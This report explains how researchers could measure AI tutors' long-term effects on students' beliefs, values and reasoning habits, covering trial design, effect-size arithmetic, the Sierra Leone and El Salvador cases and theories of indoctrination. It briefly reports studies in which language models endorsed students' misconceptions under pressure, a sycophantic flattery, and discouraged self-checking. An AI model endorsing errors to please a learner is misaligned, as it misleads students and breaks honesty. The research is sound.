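# Measuring how AI tutors change students' beliefs and reasoning habits over years

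## What an AI tutor may change besides test scores

An AI tutor is software that helps a student learn through conversation, using a language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The student types or speaks a question, and the tutor explains, sets a problem, comments on an attempt or asks a question back. Researchers who test these tools mostly want to know whether students score higher in an examination weeks or months later. But a student who works with a tutor from age 12 to 16 may also come to believe different things about history or science, and to handle unanswered questions differently. Measuring those changes requires other instruments and much more time.

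A general chatbot such as ChatGPT does more or less what its user asks, including writing a student's essay. An AI tutor uses the same kind of model under instructions to teach. The only difference between the two can be a single setting. For example, Google's chatbot Gemini has a Guided Learning mode, and for the trial in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the company limited the students' accounts to that mode.

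Older tutoring software mostly uses problems and hints that people wrote in advance. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one such platform, ASSISTments, where teachers assign small amounts of mathematics practice and students get instant feedback. A researcher can read nearly everything such a program will ever display. An AI tutor writes a new reply each time, so two students in one class may get different accounts of the same event, and nobody has read either one beforehand.

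### Beliefs, values and reasoning habits

A belief is what a student takes to be true, with some degree of confidence. For example, a student may believe that alliances caused the First World War. Historians have argued for a century over how much weight to give the alliance system and how much to give decisions in Berlin and Vienna, so a tutor can give an accurate answer that leans either way. If its explanations keep emphasizing the alliances, students may become more confident in that belief than the evidence justifies. An exam that gives marks for any well-argued cause would not detect the change.

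A student's values are what they think is good, important or fair. Tutors constantly comment on students' work, and their praise implies a standard for good work. If a tutor praises essays for a bold thesis but seldom for treating the other side fairly, its students may come to value boldness, even if no designer intended that.

A reasoning habit (some researchers say "epistemic habit") is what a student usually does when forming or checking a belief. Suppose a pupil gets stuck on an equation and asks for help. One tutor gives the solution, while another asks the pupil to suggest a first step. After several hundred such exchanges, a pupil using the first tutor may have learned to ask for help early, while a pupil using the second may have learned to keep trying.

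Researchers have not settled whether students learn more mathematics or science from a tutor that gives answers or one that gives hints, let alone which leaves better habits. In a November 2026 Stanford University review of causal research on generative AI in education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe two experiments that had opposite results. Bastani and colleagues found that Turkish high-school students who practised with a general chatbot did worse in an exam than students whose tutor withheld answers and gave hints. Cao and colleagues found that, among 199 American college students, an immediate answer with an explanation led to higher scores than encouragement and hints did. Yet the students who got hints resubmitted their work more often, and reported more effort and more independence. A school that judged Cao's two versions by test scores alone would pick the one that gives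 answers, but those scores don't show whether years of hints would make students more persistent.

### How a randomised trial isolates an effect

Comparing students who use a tutor a lot with students who use it little doesn't by itself show what the tutor changed. Barshay reports a study of Goblins, a mathematics tutor that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 middle-school students in 2025–26. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. The data fit either of two explanations: the tutor may have helped, or keener students may have practised more and would have scored higher anyway. The problem is worse for reasoning habits, because persistence is itself one reason students use a tutor.

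A randomised trial assigns the tutor by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, and those differences tend to shrink as the trial grows. In an invented example, researchers randomly assign 100 of 200 pupils to an AI tutor. A year later, every pupil reads 20 claims on a screen, and the researchers count how many the pupil checks against another source before accepting or rejecting them. Pupils assigned to the tutor check 7 claims on average, and pupils without it check 8.

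A difference of one claim is hard to compare with a difference in marks or questionnaire answers, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much students' scores vary. If the SD here is 4 claims, roughly two-thirds of students in the comparison group check between 4 and 12, and the effect is −0.25 SD.

That figure is the intention-to-treat effect, the average difference between pupils assigned the tutor and those not, whether or not they used it. If 20 of the 100 pupils assigned the tutor never opened it, they stay in the calculation. The comparison group contains about 20 similar pupils, but nobody can identify them, so dropping the non-users from the tutor group alone would bring back the problem with Goblins.

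To estimate the tutor's effect on the pupils who used it, researchers also assume that being assigned to it did not affect the 20 who ignored it. The assigned group made 100 fewer checks than it would have made otherwise (100 pupils times one claim). If the whole reduction came from the 80 users, each checked 1.25 fewer claims on average, an effect of −0.31 SD. This is the complier effect, the estimated effect on pupils who used the tutor only because they were randomly assigned to it. The simple division works when nobody in the comparison group gets access to the tutor. An education ministry deciding whether to buy the tutor needs the intention-to-treat effect, because some pupils in its schools will ignore it too. The complier effect is closer to what the tutor does to a pupil who uses it, but estimating it requires the extra assumption.

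A larger invented trial, which later examples also use, involves 80 schools with 100 pupils each, all aged 12 at the start. Researchers randomly assign 40 schools to receive an AI tutor in mathematics, science and history, while the other 40 continue teaching without one. They follow all 8,000 pupils for four years. This is a cluster trial, which randomly assigns whole classes or schools instead of individual students. Pupils copy one another's methods and share teachers, so giving a tutor to half a class would indirectly affect the other half. Assigning whole schools avoids most of this effect but makes the results less precise, because pupils in the same school resemble one another and 8,000 pupils in 80 schools therefore provide less information than 8,000 unrelated pupils would.

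### Eight weeks in Sierra Leone

A trial from late 2025 shows what researchers usually measure. Google and its partner Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for the children who learn least, enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, they randomly assigned Guided Learning to half of the classrooms. Google asked teachers in those classrooms to use it in two of the four weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks, or 12 hours in total, but the classrooms averaged about 15 hours. Students worked in pairs, sharing one device, and the teacher opened each lesson and led a discussion after the pair work. Teachers in both groups received the same training.

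The intention-to-treat effect on a mathematics test was 0.258 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, so the true gain could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. Google equates 0.258 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That would be a very large gain from about 15 hours of tutoring, but the conversion relies on a benchmark from low- and middle-income countries, in which an ordinary year of school adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD.

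Google estimates an effect of 0.380 SD for the 69% of students who reached 12 hours of use. The calculation follows the invented example (0.258 divided by 0.69 is 0.37) and makes the same assumption, which here means that students who used Gemini for less than 12 hours gained nothing. That is hard to believe of a student who used it for ten hours. Google also estimates a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, which would make 12 hours worth about 0.19 SD, half as much. Part of the gap arises because some classrooms used Gemini for more than twice the requested time, but the complier effect still depends heavily on where researchers draw the line between exposed and unexposed students.

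The trial provides good evidence about mathematics scores. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the analysis in advance and had an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, write the tests and score them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The trial provides no evidence about beliefs or values, because the students took only a mathematics test before and after and an English reading test at the start.

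The 113,344 messages that Google recorded provide slightly more evidence about reasoning habits. Students sought a direct answer in only 5.0% of the conversation by volume. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave solutions in 2.1%. Students sent these messages in class, while a teacher walked round the room. The comparison classrooms produced no conversations for comparison, and Google could not link messages to individual students' test scores because students shared devices. Nobody recorded what students did when they next got stuck at home.

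The tutor changed even during this short trial. After six weeks, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro on its normal release schedule. A school would go through many such replacements over four years.

### El Salvador's pilot schools

Schools are already adopting AI tutors without waiting for longer trials. *Welcome to the 'Wild West' of AI in schools* (Gaines, 2026) describes American districts where chatbots give students feedback on their work, while research on how AI can help students remains extremely limited. El Salvador is putting AI tutors into its whole public school system. Its programme began with ten schools in 2024, according to *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026). *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) reports that a pilot in 171 schools ran for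 a little over a year and that the programme has since grown to more than 1,000 schools. It also reports that President Nayib Bukele plans to reach every public school within 18 months. The reform programme that the World Bank (2026) approved in March covers grades 2 to 11. If the tutors are introduced in all of those grades, a child could work with one for ten school years.

Which tutor the pilot used is less clear than the publicity suggests, and the evidence doesn't support crediting its test scores to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 30 August 2026 Musk wrote that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador". Bukele replied that he would have great news about this in a week, according to *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026), and he announced the pilot's scores within that week. But the pilot was already under way by December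 2025, when xAI agreed to bring Grok into more than 5,000 Salvadoran schools (Associated Press, *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI*, 2025). *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) lists Grok, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as partners for the AI tools, without matching any of them to the 171 schools.

The scores come from PISA for Schools, a version of the international PISA tests that lets schools compare themselves with countries. In June 2026, 1,198 students from the pilot schools took it, and Bukele announced that their results in reading, mathematics and science were comparable with the 2022 averages for Germany and Sweden. Measuring the tutor's effect would require knowing what the same schools would have scored without it, which can't be learned from national averages.

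The schools were not chosen at random either. They joined because they had the infrastructure, the internet connection and a community willing to adopt the new model, and Bukele himself acknowledged a selection effect, according to Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026). They may have been well ahead of other Salvadoran schools before they had any AI tutor, so the country's PISA 2025 averages cannot replace the missing comparison group. Those averages were between 346 and 385 points depending on the subject, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026). The sample also averages only about seven students per school, so the results depend a good deal on how the organisers picked those students.

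The pilot schools received teacher training, new materials and monitoring along with the tutor. Bukele reports that teacher attendance in these schools rose from 76% to 97% (El Salvador in English, *El Salvador’s AI Education Pilot Coincides With Teacher Attendance Rising*, 2026). Higher attendance is a serious rival explanation for better scores, and Bukele has cautioned against crediting the AI tutors alone. He argues that the government can reproduce the pilot's conditions elsewhere by installing internet connections and training staff. That is a reasonable case for expanding the whole package, though willingness is harder to provide than internet access, and the tutor's share of the result remains unknown.

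If schools get an AI tutor in stages, a ministry can cheaply find out whether it changes more than test scores. The ministry can randomly choose the order in which schools join, then test pupils at early and late schools at the same time, on how they check claims as well as on mathematics. This comparison is possible only until every public school has the tutor.

### The search for studies longer than a year

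The Stanford review by Walker and colleagues covers 52 papers with strong causal evidence, published up to June 2026. Its synthesis reports no study that followed individual students' beliefs or reasoning habits for more than a year. Even the lasting gains it describes in ordinary learning were measured three days to a week after the first test. Many experiments are far shorter than a school term. In one that *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises, 572 university students had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice. Longer ones include a five-month programming course in Taiwan and a one-semester trial at the University of Maryland, where Barshay reports that an AI assistant lowered students' grades.

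Some studies in the Stanford review touch on habits and trust. Islam and colleagues had 42 American undergraduates use AI under different rules, and those who had to answer on their own first rated it less credible than those with free access. Fütterer and colleagues gave German students in grades 7 to 9 a chatbot that prompted them to use learning strategies, and found no significant improvement in strategy use over standard ChatGPT. Rismanchian and colleagues studied an online mathematics platform after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on written problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, and they did worse on the written ones in supervised tests. This looks like a change in how students study outside any experiment, but the comparison is between kinds of problem, and the likely cause is a general chatbot that students found for themselves.

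The review draws mainly on preprints and includes only studies that meet its standard for causal evidence, so it could have missed a long descriptive study or one in a specialist journal. Illingworth and Austin (2026), in *AI Changes the Learner. But Do We Know How?*, reach a similar but narrower conclusion, that no study has yet shown that AI causes lasting changes in a learner's judgement. Austin, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, is helping to lead several studies that follow learners over time in the United States and elsewhere. As of September 2026, her team had released no findings.

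## Choosing which changes to measure, and compared with what

Researchers planning a study longer than a year have to decide what to look for before they write any questions, because an AI tutor could change many things. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) divides the harms a tutor could do to learning into 11 categories and 48 narrower risks, from shallow learning to emotional attachment. If researchers measured all 48 in a trial of a tutor that changed nothing, they should still expect two or three statistically significant effects by chance at the usual 5% threshold (48 × 0.05 = 2.4). It is safer to choose a few outcomes in advance and write down the expected direction of each change, the comparison and the smallest change that would matter.

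### Four kinds of outcome

Some questions have a known right answer. Many people believe that antibiotics kill viruses, and a tutor that persuades a pupil otherwise has improved that pupil's beliefs. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, considers a convenient test for such questions: whether an examiner could mark a pupil wrong for disagreeing. An examiner could mark down a pupil who writes that the sun goes round the earth, but not one who prefers pink to blue. Tillson also argues that teachers have a special duty to teach the truth where false beliefs are harmful. A trial with room for only 20 questions could likewise choose those where a false belief would do the most harm. A mistake about antibiotics can lead someone to take the wrong medicine, while a wrong date for a treaty rarely hurts anyone.

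Tutors can make these beliefs worse as well as better. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 360 misconceptions in six subjects, using a simulated student who resists correction. For example, the student claims that class notes support the mistaken view, or begs the tutor not to call it wrong. Both models sometimes endorsed the error. No real students took part, so the study doesn't show how many would have kept the misconception, but a long trial should include some errors that students are likely to defend.

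When a belief or value is contested, researchers can report that pupils' views shifted but can't call the shift an improvement. For example, there is no agreed answer to how much the alliance system contributed to the First World War. Researchers can still score a related skill, such as how well pupils state the best case for a view they reject.

It isn't always obvious which beliefs count as contested. Politicians argue about the causes of climate change, for example, while climatologists overwhelmingly agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* (2025) describes two rules for deciding. Under a political rule, a question is open if it is a live issue in political decision-making. Under an epistemic rule, a claim is settled if the most authoritative experts have established it. The political rule may be good for choosing what a class should debate, but the epistemic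 rule is better for scoring answers, because political disagreement doesn't change whether an answer is correct.

A few values may also have something like a correct answer. Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, argues that everyone has good reason to accept basic rules against killing, stealing and lying. He reasons that people are roughly equal in strength, care less about strangers than about themselves and their families, and compete for scarce resources, so without such rules they would keep falling into conflict. Critics reply that this doesn't give people a reason to obey if they can break the rules secretly while everyone else follows them. Hand answers that such deception is hard to keep up, and that people care at least somewhat about those they would harm. Whoever is right, few parents would want researchers to report a rise in support for cheating as a neutral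 change.

An average can also hide a change in contested beliefs. If students at both extremes moved towards the middle, the average could stay the same while the range of opinion shrank. In *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) worry that ready-made answers push students towards the same conventional ideas. They argue from existing literature and did not run a trial, but their concern is a reason to list the spread of answers as a separate outcome.

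Beliefs about knowledge and authority concern what makes a claim trustworthy. A pupil may think, for instance, that a fluent answer needs no source, or that historians who disagree are just giving opinions. More trust in the tutor is neither good nor bad in itself. Nobody has time to check everything, so a pupil who trusted no one would learn very little. Researchers can instead score whether pupils trust the right answers. Suppose one pupil accepts 95% of a tutor's correct answers and 90% of its mistakes, while another accepts 80% and 30%. The second pupil is much better at telling correct answers from mistakes, with a gap of 50 percentage points between the two rates instead of 5. Tanchuk and Taylor (2025), in *Personalized Learning with AI Tutors*, make accuracy only one of five criteria for trust, along with accountability and transparency, so a pupil could reasonably hesitate to trust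 an accurate tutor whose maker won't explain how it works.

Whether a reasoning habit is good depends on the task. Checking all 20 claims on a list wastes time if ten are obviously true, and so does persisting for an hour with a hopeless method. Researchers therefore need tasks on which they know a habit helps. For example, checking every claim helps when all the claims on a list are plausible but half are false. A simple count of requests for help would also miss the difference between asking for a hint and asking for the answer.

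Researchers also need to decide whether pupils may use the tutor during the measurement. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues) summarises five decades of research on calculators in schools. Students who practised with calculators and then took tests without them gained little but lost nothing, while students who had calculators in both settings improved consistently. In a four-year trial, the more worrying possibility is that a pupil reasons well with the tutor but gives up without it, so pupils should do at least one task without the tutor.

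Which changes to measure also depends on the school subject. Hazra and colleagues tested 11 language models in long mathematics conversations. They found metacognitive harm, such as discouraging students from evaluating their own work, in 92.8% of cases and epistemic harm, such as presenting claims without sources, in 26.0%. The researchers wrote the student's messages to provoke such failures, so the figures don't measure how often they happen in a classroom. But the results suggest that trials in mathematics should measure self-checking before beliefs about authority.

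### Separating teaching from unwanted influence

Researchers need some way to judge how a tutor caused a change in belief, because a pupil can come to a true belief in a bad way, and excellent teaching may shift a contested belief. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, divides theories of indoctrination into those about what teachers teach, those about how they teach it and those about the result. The philosopher John White adds intention, holding that an indoctrinator must be trying to prevent reflection on a belief. That definition fits AI tutors badly, because they may be slanted without anyone intending it.

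Hand's theory is easier to use, because it concerns the result of teaching. On his account, indoctrinated students hold a belief on some basis other than evidence and argument, so contrary evidence has little effect on them. Researchers can test for this directly by giving students good evidence against a belief they have formed and recording how much they change their minds. The evidence has to be good, because a student who understands evolution will also, rightly, be unmoved by a bad argument against it.

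Writers on manipulation have proposed other definitions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives counterexamples to the main ones. If manipulation is hidden influence, then nagging doesn't count, since nobody fails to notice it. If it is any non-rational influence, then a graphic warning about smoking counts, which seems too harsh. Still, three questions from these debates are useful for judging a tutor:

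- Did the student change because of reasons that he or she can assess?
- Would the student endorse the change after learning how it came about?
- Did the tutor present rival views?

The question about endorsement comes from the philosopher John Christman. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020) quotes his conditions, under which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. The lack of resistance must not come from something that inhibits reflection. Christman wrote about desires, but the idea extends naturally to beliefs.

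When a tutor teaches evolution as true, a 12-year-old can follow how bacteria become resistant to a drug but has to take the dating of fossils on trust. Tillson, following Hand, counts trust in an intellectual authority as a rational way to acquire a belief, and points out that in practice nobody can do without testimony. So the tutor does reasonably well at giving pupils good reasons for their beliefs. It is harder to judge whether a pupil would endorse the change, because one whose family rejects evolution might object to it however the tutor brought it about. Researchers should count that objection only if it concerns the method, for example that the tutor hid something, rather than the conclusion alone.

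The tutor also doesn't have to present creationism as a serious rival. Hand argues that teachers should teach as true what is known to be true and stay neutral where the evidence leaves a question open, a rule he calls the epistemic criterion. Warnick and Smith object that the evidence alone can't settle how firmly to teach a claim, because learning to be rational has several dimensions. Hand still defends the criterion in *Revisited* (2025). Their dispute is about how to teach, so a researcher can mark answers about evolution right or wrong without resolving it.

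A tutor that praises every essay gives a pupil no reason to think any particular one is good. A pupil who grew more confident because of the praise would probably lose that confidence on learning that everyone gets it. But the same pupil might be glad that the praise kept them writing. Researchers should therefore ask about each change separately, because one feature of a tutor can have both welcome and unwelcome effects. The question about rival views doesn't help here, since general praise takes no side in a dispute.

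Kasneci and Kasneci object to tutors that, under pressure, endorse errors they should correct or are vague about them. They don't object to warmth or caution, and they accept that strong correction can put some learners off.

The hardest case is a tutor that omits one side of a dispute. Suppose it explains the First World War through the alliance system and never mentions the decisions in Berlin and Vienna. Every reason it gives is accurate, and pupils can assess each one, so researchers would miss the problem if they asked only the question about reasons. They would find it with the other two questions, because the tutor presented no rival view and many pupils would object on learning what it left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation gives the similar example of food labels, which may steer shoppers towards health and away from taste using only true information. In the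 invented trial of 80 schools, researchers could test for pupils' objections after the final measurement by showing them the omitted side and asking them again about the causes of the war. Some pupils would change their answers merely to please the researchers, so the results would need careful interpretation.

Sonia Maria Pavel, a philosopher at Clemson University, doubts that any such criteria can separate education from indoctrination. *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes an Idaho teacher who got into trouble over a classroom sign reading "Everyone is welcome here". Bare walls would also have shaped the pupils, but in a different way. Young children can't weigh arguments about a flag on the wall, because they are still learning how to weigh arguments at school. Even a college student who reads Rousseau and Kant can't judge whether they belonged on the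 syllabus. Pavel concludes that critical thinking develops from influences that nobody could justify to the student beforehand, and that talk of indoctrination lets people avoid arguing about what schools should teach.

One reply is that some influence being unavoidable doesn't make all influence acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't help bumping into people. It would still be wrong for him to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door. A tutor's designers might not act deliberately, but Tillson counts negligence as wrongdoing too. A company that never checks whether its history tutor leaves out one side can't defend itself by saying that all teaching leaves something out.

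Researchers running a trial don't need to find a neutral kind of schooling, because they are comparing two kinds that both shape pupils and estimating the difference. Pavel's objection still applies when somebody has to decide whether that difference is welcome, which no statistical method can settle. Parents, teachers and the state all have some claim to a say in that decision. Researchers can ask all of them which shifts they would object to before anyone has seen the results, so that the results don't influence their standards.

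### Choosing the comparison

A trial estimates a difference, so its result depends as much on the comparison group as on the tutor. In the earlier invented example, pupils with an AI tutor checked 7 of 20 claims and pupils without one checked 8, with a standard deviation of 4. Suppose the researchers had also randomly assigned pupils to a human tutor, older tutoring software or a general chatbot, and those groups had checked 9, 7 and 6 claims. The AI tutor's effect would be −0.25 SD against no tutor, −0.50 SD against the human tutor, zero against the older software and +0.25 SD against the chatbot. Newspapers could therefore report that the AI tutor makes pupils less careful or more careful, depending on which comparison they used.

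Comparing pupils who have the tutor with pupils who don't shows what happens when a school adds the tutor to ordinary teaching, which is what an education ministry usually wants to know. But many pupils without the tutor will ask ChatGPT for help at home, so the result will move closer to that of comparing the tutor with a general chatbot.

Comparing AI tutors with human tutors helps researchers find out whether an effect comes from the software or from one-to-one help of any kind, since a child with a patient adult always at hand may also learn to ask for help early. But if the software does half a standard deviation worse than human tutors, that is no reason for a school that could never afford them to refuse it.

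Comparing AI tutors with older tutoring software isolates what open-ended conversation adds to prepared problems and hints. Voinea and colleagues report that calculators caused no general loss of mathematical skill, but that finding can't establish the effect of open-ended conversation, because a language model can also set up the problem and interpret the result, which a calculator leaves to the student.

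A general chatbot is the right comparison for a school choosing between products, or one whose pupils will use AI regardless. Comparing a tutor with a chatbot shows whether instructing the AI to teach makes a difference, as it seemed to for the Turkish students whose tutor withheld answers. Favero and colleagues expect a large difference, because they trace most of the harm to AI that replaces effort instead of supporting it. But *Why the User-Friendliness of AI Undermines Education* (2026), a commentary, argues that the evidence doesn't yet justify even constrained educational AI. Doing better than a chatbot also proves little if the chatbot does a lot of damage. In the invented example, pupils with the tutor check more claims than pupils with the chatbot, but pupils with no AI check more than either group.

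The hypothetical trial of 80 schools compares the tutor with ordinary teaching, including any AI tools pupils find for themselves. Testing all four comparisons at once would leave only 16 schools in each of five groups, too few to detect modest effects. Whichever comparison researchers choose, both groups of teachers should get the same general training, as they did in Sierra Leone, so that the effects of the training aren't attributed to the tutor.

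### The smallest change that would matter

Researchers should decide how large a change would affect somebody's decision separately from working out how small a change the trial can detect. A trial with 8,000 pupils may detect changes too small for anyone to care about, and a trial with too few may miss changes that matter a great deal. Test scores can at least be roughly converted into months of schooling, but persistence and trust have no such conversion, so researchers have to judge how large a change matters by considering its consequences.

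A fall from 8 checked claims in 20 to 7 would mean 50 fewer checks a week in a school of 100 pupils (100 × 10 × 0.05), if each pupil meets ten doubtful claims a week and checks them as often as in the test. If a fifth of the claims are false, the pupils would together accept at most ten more false claims a week. A head teacher might think preventing this is worth an extra lesson on checking sources, but not worth giving up a large gain in mathematics. Another might disagree, so the researchers should ask several head teachers, along with parents and pupils, and settle the threshold before the trial starts.

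When to measure an outcome depends on how fast it could change. One good lesson can correct a belief about antibiotics, whereas a habit of asking early may take hundreds of exchanges to form. The invented trial measures beliefs about the First World War just before pupils study it in the third year and again at the end of the fourth, but tests habits every year.

Every entry in the table below is invented. The entries are for a tutor that gives hints before answers, and the comparison is always with the 40 schools without the tutor, under the conditions listed. Each threshold is set at one-twentieth of the scale, as a placeholder for the one that teachers, parents and pupils would choose.

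| Outcome | Expected direction | Conditions in the comparison schools | Time of measurement | Smallest change that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer: common science misconceptions rejected, out of 20 | More | Same science syllabus | Start and end of each year | 1 misconception |
| Contested belief: weight given to alliances as a cause of the First World War, 0–100 | None predicted; report the shift only | Same history syllabus | Before the topic in year 3; end of year 4 | 5 points either way |
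| Companion skill: marks for stating the best case for the view the pupil rejects, out of 20 | None predicted; a higher mark is better | Same history syllabus | Before the topic in year 3; end of year 4 | 1 mark |
| Value: importance of treating the other side fairly in an essay, 0–100 | None predicted; report the shift only | Same essay assignments | Start; end of years 2 and 4 | 5 points either way |
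| Authority: share of an AI tutor's correct answers accepted, minus share of its mistakes accepted | Smaller gap | Same answers, also labelled as an AI tutor's | Start; end of years 1 and 4 | 5 percentage points |
| Habit: claims checked, out of 20 | Fewer | Same claims and the same access to sources | Start and end of each year | 1 claim |
| Habit: minutes spent on a hard problem before asking for the answer, up to 20 | More | Same problem, with no AI available to either group | Start and end of each year | 1 minute |

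## Measuring beliefs and values

Researchers have to infer beliefs from what pupils say or do, and a poor question can make a belief seem to change when it hasn't, or hide a real change. Asking pupils to rate true and false claims works well when the correct answer is known. For values and contested beliefs, researchers mostly ask pupils how far they agree with a set of statements. Most experiments on whether conversations with AI shift adults' attitudes use the same method.

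### Agreement scales

To measure how much pupils value treating the other side fairly in an essay, researchers could write eight statements, such as "A good essay explains why someone might disagree with it" and "Mentioning the other side's best argument weakens an essay". Pupils rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers reverse the scores for statements that oppose fairness, such as the second one, then average all eight scores and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100. An average of 3.6 becomes 65, because (3.6 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.65.

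Using several statements takes longer than using one but gives a more reliable score, because an answer to a single statement depends a lot on its exact wording and on the pupil's mood. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between pupils. If answers to any two of the statements correlate at 0.25, one statement has a reliability of 0.25, four have 0.57 and eight have 0.73. (For k statements with correlation r, reliability is kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).) Noise also makes effects look smaller when researchers express them in standard deviations, because it increases the spread of scores. The observed effect is the true effect times the square root of the reliability, so a true effect of 0.20 SD would appear as 0.17 SD with eight statements and 0.10 SD with one.

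Some pupils agree with almost anything, so a scale needs some statements that express the belief and others that express its opposite. Younger pupils often misread the reversed statements, especially those containing "not". Answers to the two kinds of statement can then form separate clusters, which researchers may mistake for two different beliefs. Researchers can reduce this problem by avoiding negatives and by asking a few pupils aged 12 and 16, before the trial, to explain each statement in their own words. They should also check the scale against behaviour. For example, if pupils who score high on open-mindedness are no more likely to mention opposing views in real essays, the scale probably measures something else.

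### Rating true and false claims

Discernment is how much more a student believes true claims than false ones. Suppose pupils rate ten true and ten false science claims from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). If they average 5.0 for the true claims and 3.0 for the false ones, their discernment is 2.0 points. If the averages a year later are 4.5 and 2.5, the pupils believe the false claims less, but their discernment is still 2.0 because their belief in the true claims has fallen by the same amount. Researchers in the Indian state of Bihar have had schoolchildren rate claims.

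If a test contained only false claims, students who had become more doubtful of everything would appear to have improved. This has happened with Bad News, a game meant to teach people to recognise misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who found that in all but two cases the game made players more sceptical without making them better at telling true news from false.

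Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 results from 67 articles with 194,438 participants. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 SD, but they erred more by doubting true stories than by accepting false ones. They were much more sceptical of headlines that clashed with their politics than of those that matched, but their discernment (how well they told true news from false) was about the same for both. Studies that used yes-or-no answers found lower discernment than those with a four-point scale, so a long trial should keep the same answer scale throughout.

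The choice of claims also matters. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, asked 749 American adults to rate 7 true and 13 false claims. Some participants first received a briefing on common persuasion strategies, with a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. Their discernment was 0.23 points higher than that of participants who got no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant. On unfamiliar claims, the gain was 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). Average belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, so the briefing didn't make people more doubtful in general.

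Guo and colleagues relied on participants to report which topics were familiar. If the tutor made a topic familiar during a four-year trial, researchers would be comparing different claims in the two groups. They can avoid this by sorting the claims before the trial by whether the syllabus covers them.

### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is how closely a student's confidence matches how often the student is right. As *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) explains, a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across many judgements is correct about 70% of the time. A simple way to score calibration is to subtract the percentage of correct answers from average confidence, as *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* does for general-knowledge questions.

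In an invented example, Amina and Ben each judge ten claims true or false and say how sure they are, from 50% (guessing) to 100% (certain).

| Pupil | Right when 90% sure | Right when 60% sure | Total right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Ben | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% | 75% | 15 points |

Both are overconfident by 15 points, but Ben's confidence is far more useful. If each checked only the claims they felt unsure about, Ben would find all four of his mistakes and Amina would find two of hers. To measure this difference, researchers can compare each pupil's right answers with their wrong ones, pair by pair, and count how often the pupil was surer of the right one, with ties counting as half. The result is 50% for Amina, no better than chance, and 92% for Ben.

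This second measure is hard to use in a short school test. It needs both right and wrong answers from the same person, and in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 303 of 704 participants had only one kind. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found that most such measures gave inconsistent results when people repeated the test. Even with 400 trials per person, the only ones with a retest correlation above 0.5 were a few that depend heavily on how well people do the task. That result comes from one dataset, but *Accuracy of confidence judgments*, which studied 113 university students during a 30-minute lesson, also found that measures like Ben's 92% were unstable, while overconfidence scores were stable. Overconfidence is therefore the better main outcome. With ten claims, one lucky guess changes a pupil's score by 10 points, but this mostly averages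 out over thousands of pupils.

Overconfidence also depends on how much a student knows. *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* reports that students in the bottom half of a class overestimated their exam grades more than those in the top quarter. A tutor that taught more science could therefore reduce overconfidence without making pupils any better at judging their own knowledge. Researchers can control for this by adjusting the difficulty so that every pupil gets about the same share of answers right. Moses-Payne, Habicht and colleagues (2021) did this in *I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice*, where 107 London pupils judged which of two colours of cartoon alien was more numerous. The computer adjusted the difficulty until each pupil was right about 70% of the time. Even with accuracy equal,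 adolescents were better than children aged 8 and 9 at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Pupils may therefore get better at judging their own answers during a long trial even without a tutor, so researchers need the comparison group to tell how much of the improvement is ordinary development.

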